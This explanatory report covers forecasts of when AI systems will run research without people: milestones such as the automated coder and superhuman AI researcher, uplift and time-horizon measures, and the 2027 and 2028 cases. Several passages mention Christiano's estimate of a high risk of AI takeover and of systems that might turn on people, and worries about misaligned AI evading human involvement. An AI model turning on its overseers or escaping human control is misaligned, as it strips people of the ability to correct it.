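# When AI will run its own research: forecasts of autonomous research and publishing, and of the move from prompted to goal-directed use

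## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do scientific work that people would otherwise do, such as reading the literature, running experiments and writing up the results. Most of the systems built for it are agents, which plan and take many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives one reply. People who build AI and people who study it disagree, sometimes by decades, about when agents will do this work without a person directing each step.

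This report covers two separate forecasts. The first is when AI systems will choose a research question, do the study, publish it and go on to the next question by themselves. The second is how soon people will move from prompting AI to giving it standing goals in everyday use. In prompted use, a person starts each task and waits for the result. With a standing goal, the system keeps pursuing an aim by setting its own tasks until someone tells it to stop.

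Autonomous research requires a standing goal, because a system that finishes one study and begins another without a person must have some aim that lasts beyond the first. But a standing goal such as "Keep my inbox sorted" requires no research. Standing goals could therefore become common years before any system runs its own research, and the number of people who use them is weak evidence that autonomous research is near.

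### The stages of the loop

People can hover near a process without affecting it, so "without a person" needs a test. A reasonable one is whether the work would stop or change if nobody turned up. A scientist who reads the log the next morning is absent. A scientist who must approve each experiment before it runs is present, even if she approves every one. Here is what absence means at each stage:

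1. Choose a question. The system picks the problem out of everything it could study. A person who hands over ten promising topics has already done much of this stage.
2. Read. The system finds earlier work, decides which of it to trust, and drops the question if someone has already answered it.
3. Design. It picks the method, the comparison group and the amount of data, and settles beforehand what result would count against its idea.
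4. Run. It writes the code, obtains the data, starts the experiments and repairs them when they fail. AI research happens almost entirely on computers. In biology somebody usually has to handle the samples, so a person can be there as a pair of hands while deciding nothing.
5. Analyse. It works out whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug, and whether to rerun, continue or give up.
6. Write. It produces the paper, which includes deciding what to claim and how strongly.
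7. Review. Another AI system, or the same one in a second pass, looks for errors before the paper goes out. Journals and conferences then run their own review, and the system has no control over whether those referees are people.
8. Submit. It picks the venue and sends the paper, and no human author has read the text or will answer for it.
9. Choose the next question. It uses what it has just learned to decide what to study now. A system without this stage turns out one paper and stops.

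Companies divide the process differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's staff use agents, sorts their work into six phases from a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Communicate" covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. The scheme has no separate phase for outside review or submission, which makes sense for a company whose results mostly go into its next model.

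Forecasters use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at judging what the results mean, so it matters at several stages of research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats taste separately from coding. Automating coding lets a company carry out its experiments faster, while automating taste improves its choice of experiments and what it learns from them.

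### From a single prompt to a standing goal

The everyday-use forecast also needs a scale, based on who starts the work and who decides what the work is. For example, a hospital pharmacist might want to follow the side effects of a new drug.

She pastes twenty case reports into a single prompt and asks which mention liver trouble. The system answers, then does nothing more until she prompts it again.

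In a delegated task, she asks an agent to search the published reports, pull out every case of liver injury, compare the rate with that of older drugs and send her a summary. The agent may take hundreds of steps over several hours. This is still prompted use, because she started the job and it ends with the summary. A lot of talk about "autonomous" agents refers to long runs like this one, which are easy to mistake for the pursuit of a standing goal.

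With a scheduled or triggered task, she no longer has to start each search. The same search runs every Monday, or whenever a regulator adds new reports. But she chose in advance what it looks for, so if patients begin to report hearing loss, a search for liver injury will not pick that up.

With a standing goal, she says something like "keep finding out whether this drug harms people, and why." The system can then notice the hearing loss, drop the liver search, ask for pharmacy records and compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, without her requesting any of those tasks. A standing goal doesn't necessarily let the system act freely, since it may still need her permission to see the records or spend money.

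In the last case, the system has entered the research loop, because it chose a question, designed a study and will use the answer to choose its next question. If it also writes up the study and submits it, the loop is complete. A simpler system with the same goal might only update a chart every week.

### The milestones forecasters use

Hardly anyone forecasts the whole loop. The published dates attach to narrower milestones, most of them about AI research inside AI companies.

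OpenAI's "research intern" is the least demanding of the forecast milestones. OpenAI defines it as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The system runs and analyses experiments and does some reading and design, but a person chooses the question. OpenAI set a deadline of September 2026 and reported that month that it had met it.

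OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, though descriptions of it have varied. When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", as Harvey (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Plan*. The news site The Decoder later described a team of agents that would tackle problems in mathematics, physics and other fields. In September 2026, OpenAI described the goal more narrowly, as a system that should work under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

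In an April 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that the difference between an intern and a researcher is how long the system works mostly alone, or how specific its task has to be. An intern can try a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect that by the end of 2026 one could simply tell a system to make the model better. On the scale above, the intern takes delegated tasks and the full researcher comes close to accepting a standing goal.

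The AI Futures Project uses two milestones that are more precisely defined. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

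These tests depend on which of two extremes a company would prefer, and no company has to carry out either one, so AC could arrive while a company still employs all its engineers. Outsiders couldn't observe it directly, and insiders might argue about it for months. The AI Futures Project therefore also gives each milestone a stricter form. An AC must match what a present-day company's human coders could do without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must pass that test and also, using 1% of the computing power, match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher.

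Older forecasts from the same circle use a harder coding milestone, the superhuman coder, so their dates can't be read as dates for AC. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required the superhuman coder to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but not to come up with experiments or rank them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, instead forecasts in *Automating AI Research* (2026) when AI research and development will be done with no human involved, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. This is the full form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI still. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a much broader system, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

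| Milestone | Part of the loop it covers | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Running and analysing, some reading and design, within one well-defined task | Choose the question, direct the work, judge the result |
| Automated AI researcher | Most of a larger project, from reading to findings | Supervise and set priorities |
| AC | The coding inside the "run" stage | Everything else |
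| SAR | All research decisions in AI development, including the choice of questions | Whatever the company prefers to keep for them |
| Clark's no-human AI research | The same, with people actually gone | Nothing inside AI development |
| TED-AI | Every stage that is desk work, in nearly any field | Physical work |

None of the six requires publication. A company could reach SAR and never release a paper, and it would have commercial reasons not to. A system could also choose small questions, write passable papers and submit them all year while falling far short of SAR. A forecast of SAR in a given year is therefore evidence about when the publishing loop could close, at least for AI research, but not about whether anyone will let it close.

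### Why "2027" and "2028" often name different events

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists half a dozen events that people may mean by "timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the first effects on the physical world. Two forecasts of 2027, for example, refer to different events. Lifland and colleagues give 2027 as the likely year of SAR, a milestone that concerns only AI research. Anthropic's "early 2027" refers to what the company calls powerful AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes the meaning of that term from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

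Forecasts for 2028 also refer to different things. OpenAI's target is a supervised AI researcher by March of that year, a date its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "plausible" in remarks quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Clark gives a probability of 60% or more that AI research with no humans will happen by the end of 2028. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of AC, which covers only coding, by mid-2028. A forecast that only coding will be automated by 2028 is much more cautious than Clark's.

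### The measures behind the dates

Forecasters get to these dates largely by extending trends, and three measures do most of the work.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks of the same length can differ widely. When METR tested GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third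 and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. The measure is hard to extend to very long work because its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve collaboration (METR, 2026). Time horizon mostly tracks the middle stages of the research loop, after somebody else has chosen the question.

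Uplift is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. An uplift figure needs to specify what became faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, what used to be a day's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, so the researcher's overall uplift is about 1.8. The company's overall progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't add. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times more productive.

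The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. No model has taken every test, and old tests become too easy to tell new models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) therefore places models and tests on one scale, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different exams. It infers how hard each test is from the models that took more than one, so a good score on a hard test counts for more.

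Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between models and the rate of change over time are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model documentation.

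None of these measures defines AC or SAR, so forecasters have to decide, largely by judgement, what horizon, uplift or score counts as either. In the *AI Futures Model* announcement, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for AC or whether AC would need a hundred-year one.

### Medians, most likely years and conditions

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The two differ when the distribution is lopsided, as it nearly always is in AI forecasts, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen very late. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave AC a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has since changed his numbers, but the long tail is typical, and it puts the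 most likely year before the median.

*AI 2027* is the best-known case of a most likely year being confused with a median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian and the Independent, among others, compared that year with the output of a newer model run with median settings. Part of the delay they reported therefore came from comparing different statistics. The output of a model with every setting at its median may also differ from the median of its simulations, and the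 forecasters adjust both by judgement before they state their own view.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a pause by companies or governments could prevent the event without proving them wrong. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by a certain date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25% (the numbers are invented). The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%. The forecaster can then say that SAR is likely by that date if there is no slowdown, but slightly unlikely overall.

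## The case that AI will do research without people in 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by more than a year. Its members' median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) now fall between May and November 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

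The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. METR's benchmark figure, a growth rate 1.9 times the old one, gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding the original pace of 1 makes 1.72.

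The rest of the argument is a feedback loop. AI that speeds up research brings the next model sooner, and that model is better at research, so it speeds research up further. METR, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, saw no evidence that a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, although its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR by the end of 2027 even if the loop doesn't get stronger and progress only continues at its recent pace.

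The speed-up surprised the forecasters. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a model that put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. On this measure, the world is now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A doubled pace can't explain the whole change in their dates, though. Eli Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030, and halving the time left until then brings it only to 2028. His old forecast also already allowed for some speed-up. To get to 2027, he has to believe either that AI is closer to matching a top researcher than he had thought, or that the pace will keep rising.

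### The August calculation

The team's previous forecast, from August 2026, is easier to check because its simplest version needs only three numbers and a calculator. It gives a date for AC, which is easier to reach than SAR because it covers only coding.

The calculation starts from software engineers' coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the team tracks uplift minus 1, which is the part AI contributes, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling every 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. After *t* months, then:

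uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

Setting uplift to 20 gives 2^(t/5) = 19. The number of doublings is log2(19), or about 4.25, and at 5 months each they take about 21 months. AC therefore arrives around May 2028.

The table below changes one input at a time, using other values that the team considered.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
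| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift at AC matters least, though it sounds like the hardest number to guess. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, because the curve is so steep by then. The present uplift matters far more, and estimates of it differ widely. The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The 1.04 comes from a METR study of software developers. Kokotajlo treated it as a rough lower bound because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

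The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold rise, or one doubling every two months. But the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. If a model that good had arrived on trend, the same rise would have taken longer, with a doubling every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

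He also argued that exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration was itself growing. That's true if staff overstate AI's contribution by the same proportion every time, but they may not, because people who have just been given a much better tool are likely to be more excited about it than they were about the last one.

The full AI Futures Model does not assume the steady doubling. In its simulations, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks, which changes the pace of AI progress, and uplift starts to grow faster than exponentially as AC approaches. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the model gave even odds of SAR before 2029.

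### Six methods for dating SAR

In November the team estimated the date of SAR in six ways.

| Method | Main input | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress, and AI's distance from the best human judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
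| Uplift per index point | Growth in uplift compared with growth in ECI scores | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumed feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the main support for the claim that SAR is likely even without further acceleration. It places AI on the range of human researchers and estimates when AI will reach the top if progress continues at its recent speed. In August the team had estimated that the best researchers' taste was roughly four times as valuable as a median researcher's. According to *2027* (2026), on the blog The Random Archivist, the method gives a 65% chance of SAR by the end of 2027.

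However, taste is hard to measure. The Random Archivist reports that on TasteVal, a test of experimental judgement, AI's performance has been doubling every three months by one measure and every 14.6 months by a stricter one. If AI needed two more doublings, they would take six months at the faster rate and nearly two and a half years at the slower. Results of this kind still persuaded Jack Clark of Anthropic in October to move his preferred forecast for AI research with no humans from 2028 to 2027.

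The latest of the six dates comes from extending staff's estimates of labour uplift along an exponential curve. Lifland and colleagues say the true date could be earlier, because the curve leaves out any extra speed from automation, or later, because staff may overrate the help they get.

The automation method uses a chart from Anthropic that sorts the company's research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led fewer than 1% of the measured tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the same data that Claude would lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

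The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, and one drawn through the same two points passes 90% around February 2027. The last tenth of the tasks may be the hardest, since researchers presumably hand over the easy ones first. SAR also requires the AI to decide that a task is worth doing, which goes beyond leading the task.

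The index method compares AI's uplift with its score on the ECI. Each recent point gained on the index seems to have multiplied uplift by more than earlier points did, and the team extrapolates that increase linearly. The forecast date depends on how much uplift there was a year ago. If staff reports are accurate, AI was already helping noticeably by then, and SAR comes in December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing until 12 months ago, almost all the growth has happened since, so the curve is steeper and SAR comes in July. Someone who distrusts the early reports of uplift but accepts METR's current estimate should therefore expect SAR sooner.

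Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. It assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better AI software speeds up the search for still better software, without more chips. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of the total research effort so far must more than double the software's efficiency. Much of the dispute about 2027 is over whether this condition holds. Because Davidson's model assumes that it does, the model can show how quickly AI could improve in that case but isn't evidence for the condition itself.

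For the last method, the team returned to the full AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-times AI-driven speed-up in November 2026. In half of these, SAR had arrived by February 2027. In the typical one, AI matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The dates moved later when the team also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly over the summer than in most of the histories originally kept.

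### How independent the methods are

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the team used the filtered histories to judge which of its settings were plausible. The labour method and the December version of the index method both use staff's estimates of their own uplift. The filtered model depends directly on METR's estimate, which draws on Anthropic's benchmark scores and staff surveys. The automation chart also comes from Anthropic. If the company's acceleration turned out to be a quirk of its benchmarks, the research-taste, index and filtered dates would probably all move later.

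The agreement is also fairly loose, since the dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Every team member's own median is later than the filtered model's date, so they evidently don't accept its output as it stands.

In August, the team had similarly dated AC from uplift, from time horizons and from the revenue of AI companies. The three methods gave basically the same answer, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident, although he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

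The November evidence is more fairly counted as two main pieces, both from Anthropic, than as six separate reasons to expect SAR in 2027. The company's benchmark scores have been rising faster, and its staff say that AI is doing more of their work. These support each other, since a company could have either without the other.

### Christiano's route to a similar view

Paul Christiano holds a similar view, based partly on different evidence. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical, and later led safety work at the US government's AI centre. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks for himself on this subject.

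In October, before METR's report appeared, Paul Christiano already saw "a real chance" that within six to 18 months people would face AI systems they could hardly defeat if those systems turned on them, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). One of his reasons was that AI had just produced, in about a month, what he considered a decade's worth of progress in mathematics.

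The following month he gave three public lectures in Toronto. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He adds that any probability is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply one.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano estimated the chance of superintelligence, as opposed to a takeover. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes his estimate of "maybe a 1/3" within one year, if companies don't slow down. He means a system much better than people at almost everything, which is at least as demanding a standard as TED-AI. His one in three by November 2027 is therefore close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% by the end of that year.

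Christiano said he had made two large updates in the previous two months, one because of METR's report and the other because of AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. His case rests partly on the same report as the AI Futures Project's. The evidence from mathematics is separate, and anyone can examine the public proofs.

It is less clear what mathematics implies for AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes Christiano's second lecture, in which he asked what would happen if machine learning had a month like the one mathematics had just had. He thinks the two fields are alike in many ways. He accepted that machine learning is "messier" and more often limited by computing power, but said it attracts far more money and attention because AI companies badly want to automate it.

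The shortage of computing power seems the more serious difference. Failed attempts at a proof use little of it, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and have a computer check the one that works. But a new idea for training large models may look good in a small experiment and fail in a big one, and a company can run only a limited number of big ones. AI could come up with ideas a hundred times faster than people do and still have to wait for results. The analogy therefore works best for the parts of AI research that take little computing power to test, such as making code run faster.

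Christiano responds to worries about bottlenecks by arguing that METR's estimate already includes them, since the pace of research roughly doubled despite limited computing power and diminishing returns. That is a good reply to the claim that bottlenecks have already stopped AI from speeding up research, but a weaker one to the worry that they will start to limit progress at three or five times the old pace.

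### Why Mowshowitz stays under 50%

Mowshowitz accepts most of this argument but still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

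Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about how much METR's report should change anyone's mind. He thinks people should have expected its findings, because AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He therefore made only small changes to his forecast, and he suspects that people who made big ones were catching up on evidence they had neglected.

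This is a fair point about the size of the November revision. If most of the evidence was available by September, the team's August dates were probably too late, and part of the revision corrects that error. The new dates could still be right, but the jump from about 2030 to 2027 doesn't mean that AI itself moved three years closer between August and November.

Mowshowitz also stresses that exponential forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the rate of acceleration. In the August calculation, shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 moved the AC forecast by half a year, and nobody can measure a doubling time that precisely from a few surveys. He therefore recommends plans that work whether or not SAR arrives in 2027.

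### Weaknesses in the evidence

Outsiders can't check the most important input. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

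METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to do this kind of work. One co-author of the report turned down a job offer that Anthropic made during the project, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). There's no sign that METR softened its findings to please the company, and it publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

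Even if METR's judgement is sound, its estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If it is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.24 times, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. A speed-up within that range would give much less reason to forecast an earlier date for SAR.

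The filtered model ignores this uncertainty by treating 1.7 as known. Kokotajlo's August model gave such a speed-up a chance of less than 4%. If the chance was 4%, and METR's findings were ten times as likely with the speed-up as without it (an invented ratio), the odds of 4 to 96 would become 40 to 96, a probability of about 29%. Someone who trusted the August model should therefore still have doubted that the speed-up had reached 1.7, and anyone who distrusted the model enough to reasonably accept that figure has less reason to rely on a filtered version of it.

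In November, however, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to and, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. He finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend would predict.

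Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Both sets of findings could be right if Anthropic has sped up while OpenAI mostly hasn't. Only one company needs to reach SAR, so OpenAI's data can't rule it out for 2027. But the data do make it less likely that better models automatically bring a large speed-up, since OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's.

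Self-reported uplift is even weaker evidence. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. By the autumn, in interviews and informal polls on Slack, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model were estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive.

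If we use 12 as the coding uplift for October 2026 in the August calculation, AC arrives about four months later, in February 2027. If staff overestimate by a factor of two, the true figure is 6 and AC arrives around August 2027. Neither date is a forecast by the AI Futures Project, and the figure is for productivity, which covers more than coding. Nobody knows how to correct for staff overestimates, and halving the figure delays AC by half a year.

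Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also looked for reasons why the AI Futures Model had failed to predict the speed-up, but came to no strong conclusion. METR's report suggests that the model was too cautious in assuming smaller speed-ups before full coding automation than the previous model had. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than the previous model's, in large part because of that assumption.

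The model could also be too optimistic in ways that METR's report doesn't reveal. Until August 2026, the model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Correcting this somewhat slowed simulated progress after AC. Lifland suspected that a shortage of good training data would also lengthen the timelines a bit. Another member, Brendan Halstead, thought that AI's poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might eventually limit its usefulness even as its technical skill kept growing. Researchers would then have to spend their time checking work that AI had produced very quickly.

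Halstead's worry matters because Anthropic staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and less from work that AI did entirely by itself. An assistant that makes a researcher several times faster may still depend on her to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. SAR requires AI to work without her, and every extrapolation from uplift assumes that AI will reach that point by becoming steadily more helpful. METR saw some signs, however, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

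## The case for 2028, in stages

A slower forecast begins with AI assistants that still need a researcher to catch their mistakes. On this view, AI takes over well-defined tasks first, then whole projects, and can do all AI research by itself around 2028. OpenAI has set a date for AI to handle whole projects. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that full automation will probably arrive by the end of 2028.

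### OpenAI's target of March 2028

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki announced OpenAI's goal during a livestream on October 28, 2025. According to The Information, Pachocki gave the dates for the research intern and the full researcher. Altman repeated them on X and added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that Pachocki wanted the intern to complete whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The full researcher would form the hypothesis itself, run the experiments, and write up the results with limited human supervision.

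In March 2026, two years before the deadline, Pachocki said AI could run experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week to code. But he wouldn't let it "design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. OpenAI says it has since built the intern on time, so most of the remaining work is design.

How much remains to be done also depends on how one describes the goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the 2028 system would set its own research questions. In its own statement that month, OpenAI promised only a supervised system and said that people still set the company's research priorities. Altman and Pachocki (2026) give the most modest version in *Built for broad benefit*, where they wrote in June that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem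 with the company's researchers.

The June version of OpenAI's goal is much easier to meet. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August. *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. If OpenAI reached a similar figure, it could reasonably say that it had met the June version, even if people still chose every research question.

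OpenAI's leaders say they want to keep people involved in research. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that deciding what is worth doing is a long-term role for people. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). He thinks the harder problem is keeping people involved once AI can do the work, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily. March 2028 is therefore a target for supervised research, and OpenAI could meet it even if AI never runs the whole research process without people.

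### Clark's forecast

In his essay on automating AI research, published in his newsletter *Import AI 455* in May 2026, Clark didn't expect AI research with no human involvement in 2026 and gave it a 30% chance in 2027. His figure of 60% or more by the end of 2028 therefore leaves about 30% for 2028 itself. He thinks that if it hasn't happened by then, the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency that people will need to invent a way past, so most of his remaining 40% presumably falls well after 2028.

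Clark and OpenAI could both be right about 2028, because a company could keep its researchers in charge even if it had a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that could train its own successor. Clark expected a weaker model to do this first, within a year or two, because frontier models cost far more and take the hard work of many people.

Clark's evidence comes mostly from tests of separate parts of AI research. The table gives the scores he reported in May 2026, all from April or earlier. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so current scores are probably higher wherever there was room to improve.

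| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Latest result in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published study from its code and find the answers in the output | 21.5% on the hardest tasks (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 contests from the website Kaggle | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small open model further to raise its test scores | None given | 25 to 28%, against 51% for human researchers (April 2026) |
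| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

One of CORE-Bench's creators has declared the benchmark solved. Reproducing a paper's results from its code is a useful skill, but the original researchers have already designed the study and written the code. MLE-Bench takes its problems from existing contests, so the AI doesn't have to choose what to work on.

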